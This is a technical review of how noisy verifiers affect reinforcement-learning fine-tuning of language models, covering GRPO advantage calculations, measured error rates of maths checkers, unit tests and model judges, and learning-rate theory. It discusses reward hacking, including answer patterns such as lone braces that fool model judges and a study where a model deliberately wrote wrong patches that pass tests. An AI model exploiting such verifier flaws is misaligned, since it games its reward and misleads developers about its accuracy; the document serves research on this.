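# Noisy verifiers and reward hacking in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning: the gap between training reward and oracle-checked accuracy

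## Training against a pass/fail verifier, and where verifiers err

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) fine-tunes language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The program compares the model's final answer with a reference answer or runs its code against tests, and the response earns a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Training then makes responses like the passing ones more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the name to Tülu 3, an open recipe for training language models, and the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Most open reasoning models now depend on RLVR. The reward takes little compute and needs no human graders, and many developers have assumed it would be hard for a model to game.

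The checking program, or verifier, is ordinary software or sometimes a second language model. It extracts an answer from free text, normalises it and compares it with a reference. It fails some right answers and passes some wrong ones, and training reinforces whatever passes, whether or not the designer meant it to pass. The harm depends at least as much on the kind of mistake as on how often it happens.

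### One prompt, eight rollouts

Suppose a prompt asks how many whole numbers there are from 5,000 to 17,000, inclusive. The answer is 12,001. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, and each response sampled from it during training is called a rollout. The training program samples eight rollouts for this prompt. This is a common number; *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) both used eight. Two of the rollouts answer 12,001, one leaves out an endpoint and answers 12,000, and the other five are much further off.

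The verifier gives each rollout its 1 or 0. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the usual training algorithm in RLVR, then scores each rollout against the others for the same prompt. The score is the advantage:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where r is the rollout's own reward. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator so that it is never zero.) With a correct verifier the group has two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433.

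If the verifier instead treats two numbers as equal when they differ by no more than one part in ten thousand, the answer 12,000 passes, the mean rises to 0.375 and the standard deviation rises to 0.484. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) audited a checker with this tolerance and found that it accepted every off-by-one answer when the reference answer was at least 10,000, and none when it was smaller.

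| Rollouts | Correct verifier: reward | Correct verifier: advantage | Loose verifier: reward | Loose verifier: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two answering 12,001 | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.29 |
| One answering 12,000 | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1.29 |
| Five further off | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.77 |

In the last step, the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make every token of a rollout more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The change is roughly proportional to the advantage, with limits on the size of a single update. The formula distinguishes good rollouts from bad ones only by their rewards. So when the verifier wrongly passes the answer that forgot an endpoint, the update reinforces that answer as strongly as the two right ones instead of mildly discouraging it, and the right answers lose about a quarter of their reinforcement.

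The same mistake has a larger effect on a prompt the policy cannot solve yet. If all eight rollouts are wrong and the verifier passes one of them, the mean is 0.125 and the advantage of the passing rollout is +2.65, twice what it was in the table. Training on that prompt then reinforces only this wrong rollout.

A verifier can also fail right answers, which removes training signal. If it fails one of the two right answers, perhaps over a stray full stop, that rollout gets −0.38, the same as the wrong ones. If it fails both, all eight rewards are 0, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the prompt. This happens often. Xu and colleagues give an example from early training in which a rule-based checker passed no rollouts for 50% of prompts. When stronger language models re-scored the rollouts, that share fell to 35%.

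Among the variants of GRPO, Dr. GRPO drops the standard deviation and DAPO discards groups whose rewards are all equal. Neither change lets the algorithm tell a false pass from a true one. Gupta and Joshi point out more generally that the mathematical analysis showing that GRPO raises the probability of success holds for any binary reward, so it applies to whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

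### Rates, gaps and reward hacking

The training verifier is the checker whose verdict serves as the reward. An oracle is a more trustworthy check of whether responses are right. Developers normally keep it out of the reward, often because it costs too much to run on every rollout. For the same set of responses, let m be the mean reward from the training verifier and a be the oracle accuracy. The verifier gap is g = m − a. In the example with the loose verifier, m is 3/8 and a is 2/8, so g is 0.125.

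A false positive is a wrong response that the training verifier passes, and a false negative is a right response that it fails. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a paper on stress-testing verifiers before training, uses the standard definitions of the two error rates. The false positive rate f is the share of wrong responses that pass, and the false negative rate n is the share of right responses that fail. In the example, f is 1/6 and n is 0. Youden's J, defined as J = 1 − f − n, measures how much more likely the verifier is to pass a right response than a wrong one. Several widely quoted figures on verifier error use other denominators and are easy to mistake for f or n.

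The designer must decide what counts as "right". In most of this literature, it means that the final answer is correct. If the designer also wants valid reasoning, then a correct answer reached through a faulty argument counts as a false positive, as Gupta and Joshi note, and every rate changes. The oracle can also be wrong. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, as their oracle and had two people re-judge 1,000 of its verdicts. Agreement was high but not complete, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

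The discussion so far concerns responses to training prompts. Developers also measure oracle accuracy on held-out prompts, which are never used in training, to see whether the learning carries over. They usually report pass@1, the probability that a single sampled response is correct. A poor held-out score does not by itself show that the verifier is faulty, because a policy trained with a perfect verifier can still do badly on held-out prompts if its training problems were too narrow.

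Reward hacking means raising the training reward by exploiting the verifier's errors, without a matching gain in true correctness. The idea is older than RLVR. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues gave a formal account of hacking a proxy reward that is not equivalent to the true one, in which some change in behaviour raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Gupta and Joshi cite this account, as do Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. The working definition here is a little wider, since it also covers a policy whose true accuracy stays flat while its reward climbs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* points out that repeated reward feedback is enough to cause hacking. The policy does not need to see the verifier's code or have anything like an intention. When a wrong response passes by luck, its advantage is positive, so similar responses become more common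 and more of them pass.

### Random, exploitable and persistent errors

Whether that loop starts depends on what causes the error. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct. Egashira and colleagues define this formally as independence from both the prompt and the response, given the true reward. Researchers usually simulate random errors by flipping rewards with a fixed probability. A policy cannot learn to cause these errors, because no feature of a wrong response makes it more likely to pass.

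Real verifiers seldom behave like this. Software is mostly deterministic, so the loose checker above will pass 12,000 for 12,001 every time. Egashira and colleagues call an error systematic when it is a function of the prompt and the response, such as when the verifier passes anything that contains a certain keyword. A systematic false positive becomes exploitable if the policy can learn to produce the feature that triggers it. Exploitability therefore depends partly on the policy. If the trigger is a string the policy never writes, no rollout collects the reward and training doesn't reinforce the exploit.

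The reference answer itself can also be wrong. Suppose the dataset's author made the endpoint mistake and recorded 12,000 as the answer. Then even a perfect comparison fails both right rollouts and passes the wrong one, which gets an advantage of +2.65 while the right ones get −0.38. This error biases training in the same direction every time the prompt is revisited, whereas random flips would partly cancel over several visits. Gupta and Joshi collect findings that wrong references affect 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a standard set of Python exercises, and about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a dataset of step-by-step judgements on mathematical solutions.

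These categories can overlap. A weak set of unit tests accepts the same wrong solutions every time its task comes up, so its errors persist like those from a wrong label, but a policy might also learn to exploit them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studies these persistent per-task errors. It quotes a limitation that an earlier paper on random reward noise states about its own method: "real verifiers have asymmetric errors and persistent biases." The standard mathematical model has the same limitation. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the verifier as a noisy channel with two constants, f and n. The paper notes that real errors can depend on content, in which case the constants are effective averages.

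### Rule-based maths checkers mostly reject

The most common verifier for mathematics is a set of hand-written rules. It extracts the final answer, often from a box that the model was prompted to put it in, normalises the notation and tests whether the answer equals the reference. Huang and colleagues took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematical training datasets, generated two responses per problem, and compared the verdicts of three popular checkers with those of GPT-4o. On responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the strongest model they sampled, all three checkers had a precision of at least 0.99, meaning that at least 99% of the responses they passed were right. Recall, the share of right responses that passed, averaged between 0.86 and 0.93 depending on the checker, so the checkers failed 7% to 14% of right answers on average (n, which is 1 minus recall).

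Calculating f from precision also requires knowing recall and the share of responses that are right. If 900 of 1,000 responses are right, a checker with a recall of 0.93 and a precision of 0.99 passes 837 right responses and about 8 wrong ones. Only 100 responses are wrong, so f is around 8%. If only 500 of the 1,000 were right, the same precision and recall would put f near 1%. High precision is therefore weaker evidence of a low f when the model is strong. Other evidence suggests that f is low for this kind of checker. Gupta and Joshi report a test on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and passed no wrong ones.

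Any teacher would accept many of the rejected answers. Huang and colleagues show a checker rejecting 45° where the reference was π/4, and n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 where the reference was the binomial coefficient "n choose 4". Rule-based checkers do much worse outside mathematics. On WebInstruct-Verified, a dataset that includes physics and finance, the three checkers accepted only 35%, 47% and 58% of correct answers.

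The often-quoted finding that 38% of the responses rejected by a rule-based verifier were correct comes from Xu and colleagues. They generated four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems, checked them with Prime Verifier, and kept the 226,000 that had a properly boxed answer but failed. Two language models then re-judged these, and a response counted as correct only if both models agreed it was. By that standard, 87,000 of the rejected responses (38.5%) were correct. A manual review of 200 of them found one mistake, so the count looks reliable. Natural language in the answer or the reference caused the most wrong rejections, followed by formatting and then notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

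That 38.5% is the share of rejections that were wrong, not the false negative rate n, although the paper's abstract is loosely worded and Cai and colleagues quote the figure as a false negative rate. We can estimate n roughly from the paper's counts. Four responses to each of 250,000 problems make about a million, of which at most about 775,000 passed. If most of those were correct, the 87,000 wrongful failures are about a tenth of all correct answers, or somewhat more if many responses had no boxed answer and so never reached the comparison. A tenth is within the 7–14% range that Huang and colleagues found, which mostly resolves the apparent conflict between the two papers.

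Xin tested checkers without model outputs, by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, so every rejection is a false negative by construction. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of them were settings of Hugging Face's Math-Verify library. The default accepted 79.9%, the version restricted to plain expressions accepted 53.8%, and the two disagreed on half of all pairs. Whitespace and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer, caused 93% of the default setting's failures. These percentages do not directly measure the false-negative rate n in training, because models do not produce trailing full stops and odd line breaks at the rate Xin's rewriting program did. On real responses, Huang and colleagues found that the same library had a recall of 0.88 to 0.95. Xin's results do show that a rule-based checker's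 error rate depends on its configuration, which papers rarely report.

The audit also included the checker with the loose tolerance. It returned a verdict on only 87.3% of the rewrites and crashed or timed out on the rest, but it judged all of those 87.3% correctly. However, it passed every off-by-one answer it judged from 10,000 up and none below. Its f over all the off-by-one answers it judged was 16%, an average that doesn't reflect its error rate on either side of that threshold.

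### Unit tests mostly accept

For programming problems, the verifier runs the submitted code against unit tests, which check that a given input produces the expected output. A test suite can only catch the mistakes its author thought of, so it mostly errs by accepting incorrect programs rather than rejecting correct ones.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, tested whether incorrect patches could pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug fixes in open-source Python projects. For each task, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote patches that were meant to be wrong but still pass, and the project's own test runner checked them. When a first attempt failed, the model got the failure logs and tried again, for up to three rounds. An incorrect patch passed on 14 of 49 tasks, which the paper gives as 28.5%, and on 9 of 49 (18.4%) when only first attempts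 were counted. In a second collection, R2E-Gym, a single attempt succeeded on 4 of 16 usable tasks.

This rate is the share of tasks for which a capable model can find at least one wrong patch that passes when it deliberately searches for one. An ordinary policy is trying to fix the bug, so its f could be far lower. The sample is also small. A result of 14 out of 49 is compatible with a true share from about 18% to 42%, and all 14 tasks came from two projects, astropy and django.

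Rajan also offers evidence closer to ordinary use. Across 134 public model submissions to the benchmark, success rates were 14 percentage points higher on the leaky tasks than on the sound ones, after adjusting for how hard human developers had rated them. This gap is consistent with models getting credit for wrong patches. However, the paper's narrow confidence interval (11.8 to 16.5 points) deserves limited weight because all 134 comparisons use the same 14 leaky tasks. If those tasks are easier in some way that the human ratings missed, every model would score higher on them for that reason.

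For simpler programming exercises, Gupta and Joshi report that enlarging HumanEval's test suites eighty-fold cut measured success rates by up to 19.3% to 28.9%. They also cite Zhang's finding that the original tests for MBPP, another set of short Python problems, accept 15.3% of the untrained model's samples that extended tests reject. On inspection, only about half of these apparent false positives were wrong, because the extended tests, which served as the oracle, also had errors.

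Test suites can also err by rejecting correct solutions. When Rajan had a language model write extra tests to close the leaks, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result rejected the official correct patch, a defect rate of 61.9%. Rajan also cites OpenAI's February 2026 announcement that it was dropping SWE-bench Verified, which reported that 59.4% of the failed tasks OpenAI examined had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI chose tasks that models kept failing, where over-strict tests would be expected, so this does not overturn the general tendency of test suites to accept wrong solutions. It does fit Gupta and Joshi's view that the direction of a checker's errors depends more on what it checks and who wrote it than on what type of checker it is.

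### Language-model judges lean towards accepting, with exceptions

Where rules are too rigid, developers use a language model to judge whether a response matches the reference. Gupta and Joshi report that one such judge passed 33.6% of wrong responses and failed 16.2% of right ones on MATH-500. They also report that AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, erred in the opposite direction, passing only 2.0% of wrong responses and failing 39.2% of right ones. However, the wrong responses in that test were artificially corrupted and may have been easy to spot.

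Huang and colleagues gave small judges, with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the responses that a rule-based checker had not passed. The general-purpose judges recognised on average between 49% and 59% of the correct ones, so their false-negative rate, n, was above 40%. Their precision was 0.66 to 0.84. Only about 17% of the responses were correct, based on the precision of a random guesser in the same test. Together, these figures imply a false-positive rate, f, of between about 2% and 6%. These judges therefore rejected most responses in ordinary hard cases.

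Model verifiers wrongly accepted strange responses much more often than ordinary ones. Huang and colleagues paired 471 problems with answers built to fool a judge. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had a false positive rate of about 5% on the ordinary leftovers, but it passed 44.4% of answers made of empty symbols, such as a lone brace, and 77.9% of those in a pattern labeled "answer explanation". Larger models are not reliably safer. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which single symbols and stock openings to a line of reasoning had average false positive rates of 80.6% with Llama-3-70B as the judge, 66.8% with Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6% with GPT-4o. The xVerify models that Huang and colleagues tested did far better, passing at most 1.1% of answers in any of the main patterns. Those models give a verdict directly, without first writing out reasoning that a misleading response could steer.

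### Why a rate measured before training may not hold

A judge with an f of 5% on one set of wrong responses and 78% on another does not have a false positive rate in the way that a coin has a probability of heads. The rate belongs to the verifier and the policy together. Sort the wrong responses into kinds, and let w be the share of each kind and p the probability that the verifier passes it. Then

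f = sum over kinds of (w × p)

Training changes the w's, because it changes what the policy writes, but the p's stay fixed as long as nobody changes the verifier. Suppose 1% of wrong responses are of a kind that passes 78% of the time, and the other 99% pass 5% of the time. Then f is just under 6%. If training raises the first kind to 90% of wrong responses, f rises to about 71% with the same verifier. The shares will tend to move in this direction because, as the advantages in the worked example show, the wrong responses that GRPO reinforces are the ones that passed.

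*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) defines in advance which responses are correct and which the verifier accepts, but treats the frequency of accepted errors as dependent on the policy's parameters, so it changes throughout training. If errors are random, every kind of wrong response has the same p, so the shares drop out of the sum and, as Egashira and colleagues note, f and n stay constant. An audit done before training is therefore reliable only for random errors, the case that real verifiers least resemble.

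The false negative rate, n, can also drift. It falls if the policy learns to write answers in the one format that the checker can parse, and it rises if the policy becomes good enough to solve problems whose answers are long and awkward to write down. Huang and colleagues saw signs of such a rise when they compared models. The Hugging Face checker's recall averaged 0.92 on the two strongest models and was higher on the weaker ones. Xu and colleagues report that by the end of training about half of the prompts had produced at least one false negative (46.7% for one model, 50.5% for another), and suggest that the policy was exploring new answer formats. This is limited evidence of drift because the count is cumulative and could only go up, even with n constant.

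There is little direct evidence about f under natural verifiers. In Gupta and Joshi, the true negative rate of one verifier that works without a reference answer fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model generating the responses got stronger, so f rose from 0.32 to 0.83. But this result came from comparing different models, not from following one model through training. Gupta and Joshi suspect that audits on fixed outputs understate how often a policy in training will find exploitable false positives, but say nobody has measured this directly.

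## What random verifier errors should do to learning

When verifier errors are random, f and n stay fixed while the policy changes, so the errors' effect on training is simple enough to calculate. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived an equation in *Rate or Fate?* for how accuracy on a single prompt changes under GRPO in this case. They concluded that random errors slow learning but do not change the accuracy it eventually reaches, provided the verifier passes right responses more often than wrong ones. Several of the derivation's assumptions fail in ordinary training runs.

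### From error rates to advantages

Take one prompt, and let a be the probability that the policy answers it correctly. Right responses pass with probability 1 − n and wrong ones with probability f, so the mean reward is

m = a(1 − n) + (1 − a)f = f + J·a

When the error rates are fixed, the mean reward m is therefore a linear function of accuracy a, and the verifier gap m − a depends only on a.

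The standard deviation in GRPO's advantage formula is σ = √(m(1 − m)), because each reward equals 1 with probability m and 0 otherwise. A right response earns 1 − n on average, so its expected advantage is (1 − n − m)/σ, which simplifies to J(1 − a)/σ. A wrong response earns f on average, and its expected advantage is −J·a/σ. Subtracting one from the other gives

expected advantage if right − expected advantage if wrong = J/σ

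Youden proposed J in 1950 for rating medical diagnostic tests. It appears here because GRPO compares rollouts only with each other. If a verifier's errors raise the pass rates of right and wrong responses by the same amount, the mean reward rises too, and subtracting the mean cancels the increase. This leaves only J, the difference between the pass rates for right and wrong responses, in the numerator.

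The σ in the denominator also depends on f, n and a. Gupta and Joshi note that noise scales the learning signal by exactly J only when the algorithm subtracts the mean without dividing by σ, as Dr. GRPO does. Under standard GRPO, a model can learn at different speeds from two verifiers with the same J.

### The learning equation

The next step is to turn advantages into a change in accuracy. Rad and colleagues first treat the policy as a choice between two options, a right response and a wrong one, governed by a single parameter z, the log-odds of being right: z = log(a/(1 − a)). A small increase in z raises the log-probability of a right response at a rate of 1 − a and lowers that of a wrong response at a rate of a. Each rollout pushes z by its advantage times the matching slope. Right responses turn up with probability a and wrong ones with probability 1 − a, so the average push is

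a · (J(1 − a)/σ) · (1 − a) + (1 − a) · (−J·a/σ) · (−a) = (J/σ) · a(1 − a)

Accuracy itself changes by a(1 − a) for each unit of z. Multiplying the two and writing η for the learning rate and t for the number of training steps gives the learning equation:

da/dt = η · (J/σ) · a²(1 − a)²

This is a mean-field equation, meaning that it replaces the luck of each group of rollouts with its average. Every factor except J is positive whenever a lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the sign of J alone sets the direction:

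- If J > 0, accuracy rises towards 1 from any starting point above 0.
- If J = 0, the average update is zero and accuracy has no direction.
- If J < 0, accuracy falls towards 0, because the verifier passes wrong responses more often than right ones.

The boundary lies at f + n = 1. Even a verifier that fails 60% of right answers and passes 30% of wrong ones stays below it, with a J of 0.1. The verifiers measured on MATH-500 are far below it. The error rates that Gupta and Joshi report give a J of about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language-model judge that passed a third of wrong responses.

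A real policy can be right or wrong in many ways. Rad and colleagues extend the equation by grouping responses into "modes", such as recurring solution paths, each with its own probability. This multiplies the original equation by a positive factor: the sum of squared shares among the right modes plus the same sum among the wrong ones. Learning is slower when the probability is spread over many modes, but the sign of J still determines the direction of learning. When J is positive, the right mode that starts out most common also displaces the other right modes, so the policy loses variety as it gains accuracy.

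### How much slower

Suppose f = 0.1, n = 0.2 and the policy is right half the time. Then J = 0.7, m = 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.45, and σ = √(0.45 × 0.55) ≈ 0.497. Right responses have an expected advantage of +0.70 and wrong ones −0.70, compared with +1 and −1 under a perfect verifier. J/σ is 1.41 instead of 2, so the policy learns about 70% as fast.

The answer matches J so closely because it was calculated at the midpoint. In general, the speed relative to clean training is J × √(a(1 − a)) / √(m(1 − m)), which varies with accuracy and with the type of error. The table applies this formula to three verifiers that all have a J of 0.7.

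| Verifier (J = 0.7) | Relative speed at a = 0.05 | At a = 0.5 | At a = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only false positives (f = 0.3, n = 0) | 32% | 73% | 83% |
| Both (f = 0.1, n = 0.2) | 45% | 70% | 36% |
| Only false negatives (f = 0, n = 0.3) | 83% | 73% | 32% |

False positives do the most harm when the policy is weak. Nearly all its responses are then wrong, so even at a modest f, many of them pass, inflating σ and outnumbering the few correct responses that pass. False negatives matter most when the policy is strong, because nearly all its responses are then correct, and those wrongly failed outnumber the few that deserve to fail.

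This pattern helps explain why false positives reduced accuracy more than false negatives did in Rad and colleagues' code-generation experiment, even at the same J of 0.3. The starting model solved about 13% of the problems. At that accuracy, J/σ is 1.55 if all the errors are false negatives and 0.68 if they are all false positives, so the equation predicts faster learning with false negatives. These figures are only a rough guide, because the 13% is an average over problems of very different difficulty. Rad and colleagues instead attribute the difference to how the two types of error behave late in training, but in that phase false negatives should be the more harmful type.

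### The late phase

As accuracy approaches 1, the remaining error 1 − a shrinks in one of two ways. Without false negatives,

1 − a ≈ 4 / (η²·J·t²)

and with them,

1 − a ≈ √(n(1 − n)) / (η·J·t)

Cutting the remaining error to a tenth takes about 3.2 times as many steps under the first formula and ten times as many under the second.

The difference comes from σ. Suppose the verifier never fails a right answer. When the policy is nearly always right, almost every rollout passes, σ becomes tiny, and the occasional wrong answer that fails gets a very large negative advantage. This partly makes up for wrong answers being rare. If the verifier also fails some right answers at random, the rewards keep varying however good the policy becomes. σ then cannot fall below √(n(1 − n)), so a rare wrong answer no longer gets such a large negative advantage. False positives alone change only the constant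 in the 1/t² pattern.

The verifier rejects a share n + J(1 − a) of rollouts, so rejected correct answers start to outnumber rejected wrong ones once the remaining error, 1 − a, drops below about n/J. A rule-based checker with no false positives would enter the slow phase at an accuracy of around 89% if n is 10%, and only near 99% if n is 1%.

### What "rate, not fate" assumes

For any J above 0, the equation gives the same final accuracy as clean training. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate", and give the example of a J of 0.5, where training needs roughly twice as many steps. The example is correct, but the paper's formula for the speed ratio is inverted, with 1/J where the equation gives something proportional to J. Twice as many steps is a fair estimate near the midpoint, but elsewhere the delay can be longer or shorter, depending on the type of error. In the worked example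 with a J of 0.7, integrating the equation shows that going from 50% to 90% accuracy takes 1.7 times as long as with a perfect verifier, and going from 50% to 99% takes 3.3 times as long.

Even if a noisy run would eventually match a clean one, that only helps a developer who can train for long enough. If the developer stops when a clean run would have reached 90%, the noisy run in the example has reached about 83%, so in practice the delay shows up as lower final accuracy. Rad and colleagues trained for 1,410 steps, and every noisy run was still behind the clean one when they stopped. They say they are agnostic about where the curves would finally have met. Egashira and colleagues, however, found that moderate random noise delayed training without significantly changing final performance, so the gap can close within a realistic budget on some tasks.

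A KL penalty has a more lasting effect. Many training set-ups charge the policy for drifting away from a reference model, usually the one it started from, and β sets the size of the charge. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, the penalty pulls the log-odds of a right answer back towards their value in the reference model. Accuracy settles where this pull balances the push from the reward:

log-odds(a) − log-odds(a_ref) = (η/β) · (J/σ) · a(1 − a)

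Here a_ref is the reference model's accuracy, and the equation is for the two-option case. J now affects where accuracy settles as well as how fast it gets there. Suppose the reference model is right half the time and β is set so that a clean run settles at 90%. With f = 0.1 and n = 0.2, the same β makes accuracy settle at about 83%. This matches the fixed-budget result, but more training would close the gap there and would not close it here. Gupta and Joshi use this argument to reconcile the mean-field theory with a study that found large losses under random noise, since that study trained with both a fixed budget and a KL penalty. When J is negative, the penalty helps, because accuracy settles below the reference model's instead of falling to zero. Rad and colleagues set β to zero in their experiments, so they did not test these predictions.

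Under the equation, a policy can improve only if it is already right some of the time, because at a = 0 the right-hand side is zero whatever the verifier. Even with a perfect verifier, learning is more than 100 times slower at 1% accuracy than at 50%. Averages are misleading here too, because a group of eight rollouts at 1% accuracy contains no right answer 92% of the time. The policy learns nothing from such a group under a perfect verifier, but a verifier with an f of 0.1 passes at least one of the eight wrong answers 57% of the time and so reinforces a mistake. The effects of these errors cancel out on average, but some remain in any finite run. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift in a small population, with fluctuations that shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the group size. A policy trained at J = 0 will still drift randomly for the same reason.

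Two verifiers with the same f and n can give different learning signals if their errors are distributed differently within a group. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) analysed noise that, with probability p, flips every verdict in a group at once. Flipping all the rewards exactly reverses every advantage, so the expected advantage is the clean one multiplied by 1 − 2p, which is J, with no extra factor for σ. If the verifier instead flips each verdict separately, the factor from the mean-field formula is smaller at most accuracies. With p = 0.1 and an accuracy of 10%, it is about 0.62 instead of 0.8. Plesner and colleagues also point out that the 1 − 2p scaling applies before clipping, GRPO's limit on the size of an update. Rad and colleagues show that clipping has no first-order effect, but only for steps small enough that the limit rarely applies.

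Some reported results do not fit the theory. Gupta and Joshi describe a Llama-3.1-8B policy that collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that noise level (J = 0.4). They also describe a Qwen2.5-Math-7B policy that gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, where J is 0 and the equation predicts no systematic gain. Researchers still disagree about what caused this gain, and possible explanations include a side effect of clipping and the model having seen test problems before this training.

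### When errors depend on the prompt or the response

The most important assumption is that f and n are the same for every prompt and response. The learning equation applies to one prompt at a time, so training can lower accuracy on some prompts even when the average J over the dataset is positive. If a prompt has a wrong reference answer, every right response fails and n is 1. J for that prompt is then −f, where f is the share of wrong responses that match the bad reference. Once the policy sometimes produces the matching answer, training on that prompt lowers accuracy, even if J averages 0.9 over the dataset.

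Leaky unit tests, which pass the same wrong programs every time, are a milder case. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* measured the share of these false positives during training in three model families. None showed the growth that a negative J would cause. The share drifted down in one family, as the theory predicts for a positive J, but stayed flat in the other two, and a follow-up run twice as long was also flat. The paper leaves open whether a longer or more sensitive experiment would find a decline. One would expect a flat share if the leaked programs receive the same reward as correct ones.

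The most serious failure occurs when some kinds of wrong response fool the verifier more often than others. A positive J guarantees only that right responses do better than wrong ones on average. A kind of response that passes with probability p has an expected advantage of (p − m)/σ, so training reinforces every kind that passes more often than average. The judge described earlier passes 78% of one rare kind of wrong response and 5% of the others. If the rare kind makes up 1% of wrong responses, the policy is right 30% of the time, and n is 0.2, then J is 0.74, well above zero. But the rare kind has an expected advantage of +1.11, almost the same as the +1.16 for right answers, while other wrong answers get −0.51.

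Reward and accuracy can then move in opposite directions. With fixed rates and a positive J this is impossible, because m = f + J·a ties the two together. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* drops the fixed rates and gives the exact condition for the tie to break. It assumes no false negatives, so accuracy is a = m(1 − h), where h is the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Accuracy falls while reward rises whenever

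m · dh/dt > (1 − h) · dm/dt

The left side is the accuracy lost because a larger share of accepted responses is wrong, and the right side is the accuracy gained because more responses pass. If reward rises from 0.50 to 0.60 while the wrong share of accepted responses grows from 10% to 30%, accuracy drops from 45% to 42%.

This result applies to plain gradient ascent on the reward, without GRPO's division by σ. Gupta and Joshi say the largest gap in the field is the lack of a theory for exploitable errors under group-relative training.

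## What injected label noise costs in final accuracy

Researchers usually measure how verifier errors affect final accuracy by adding the errors deliberately. They pick a task with a check they trust, such as a thorough set of unit tests, and run it on every rollout. The training program then flips each verdict with a fixed probability before using it as the reward. After training, the researchers use the original check to score the model on held-out prompts, and take the difference in accuracy between it and a model trained on clean verdicts as the effect of the noise.

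With this design the researchers choose f and n, so they know both exactly. For example, flipping 40% of all verdicts sets both rates to 0.4 and leaves a J of 0.2. Because the flips are random, these experiments measure the accuracy lost to a weaker signal and exclude reward hacking. Reported losses range from less than 1 point to more than 30. Much of that spread depends on whether the researchers corrupted single verdicts, all the verdicts for a prompt, or the reference answers.

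### Flipping each verdict separately

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems and tested it on 594 others. They decided independently for each rollout whether to flip its verdict, used no KL penalty, and ran every setting five times. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems.

| False positive rate f | False negative rate n | J | pass@1 after training | Change from start (points) |
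|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% | −12.6 |

Accuracy improved more at higher J, as the learning equation predicts. At J = 0.7 the policy kept nearly three quarters of the gain it made with clean verdicts, and at J = 0.3 it kept between 23% and 40%. At J = 0 its accuracy barely changed. This control run shows that training on meaningless rewards does not by itself improve this model on this task, although it does improve some other models.

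The collapse at J = −0.1 is much faster than the equation predicts. At the starting accuracy, the push towards wrong answers should be less than a seventh as strong as the push towards right answers was in the run with only false negatives, yet the policy lost almost all its accuracy in the same number of steps. Rad and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Their software gave no reward to responses that exceeded the length limit, so if a deteriorating policy writes longer responses, it receives more false negatives and J drops further below zero.

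More computing power does not always recover the loss. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. They injected false positives and false negatives and varied the number of rollouts per prompt. Adding rollouts gave sharply diminishing returns and did not close the accuracy gap to clean training. The paper presents this as evidence against the prediction that noise changes only the rate of learning, but the test is indirect, because extra rollouts make each update less random, while the theory says that making up for noise takes more updates. Even so, a developer should not expect to fix a poor verifier by sampling more.

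El Mansouri and colleagues found the largest accuracy losses from random flips. Gupta and Joshi report that independent flips lowered accuracy in that study by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. The study trained for a fixed number of epochs with a KL penalty and no clipping. Restoring clipping in a short run raised the noisy baseline by about 6 points, so some of the loss came from the training recipe.

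### Flipping a whole group at once

Plesner and colleagues used MBPP, a set of short Python problems, with 374 for training and 90 for validation. Each problem has three unit tests, and the reward is the share of tests that a program passes. The score is therefore the mean share of tests passed, which is more lenient than pass@1. The policy wrote 16 programs for each prompt, giving a grid of 48 test results. The researchers tried four ways of corrupting the grid: flipping single results, all the results of one program, one test's results across all the programs, or the entire grid. They redrew the flips each time a prompt came up.

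They studied whole-grid flips most thoroughly. The table gives results for Qwen3 8B, which scored 0.487 before training.

| Share of groups flipped | Runs | Score late in training | Difference from clean, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.890 | |
| 10% | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
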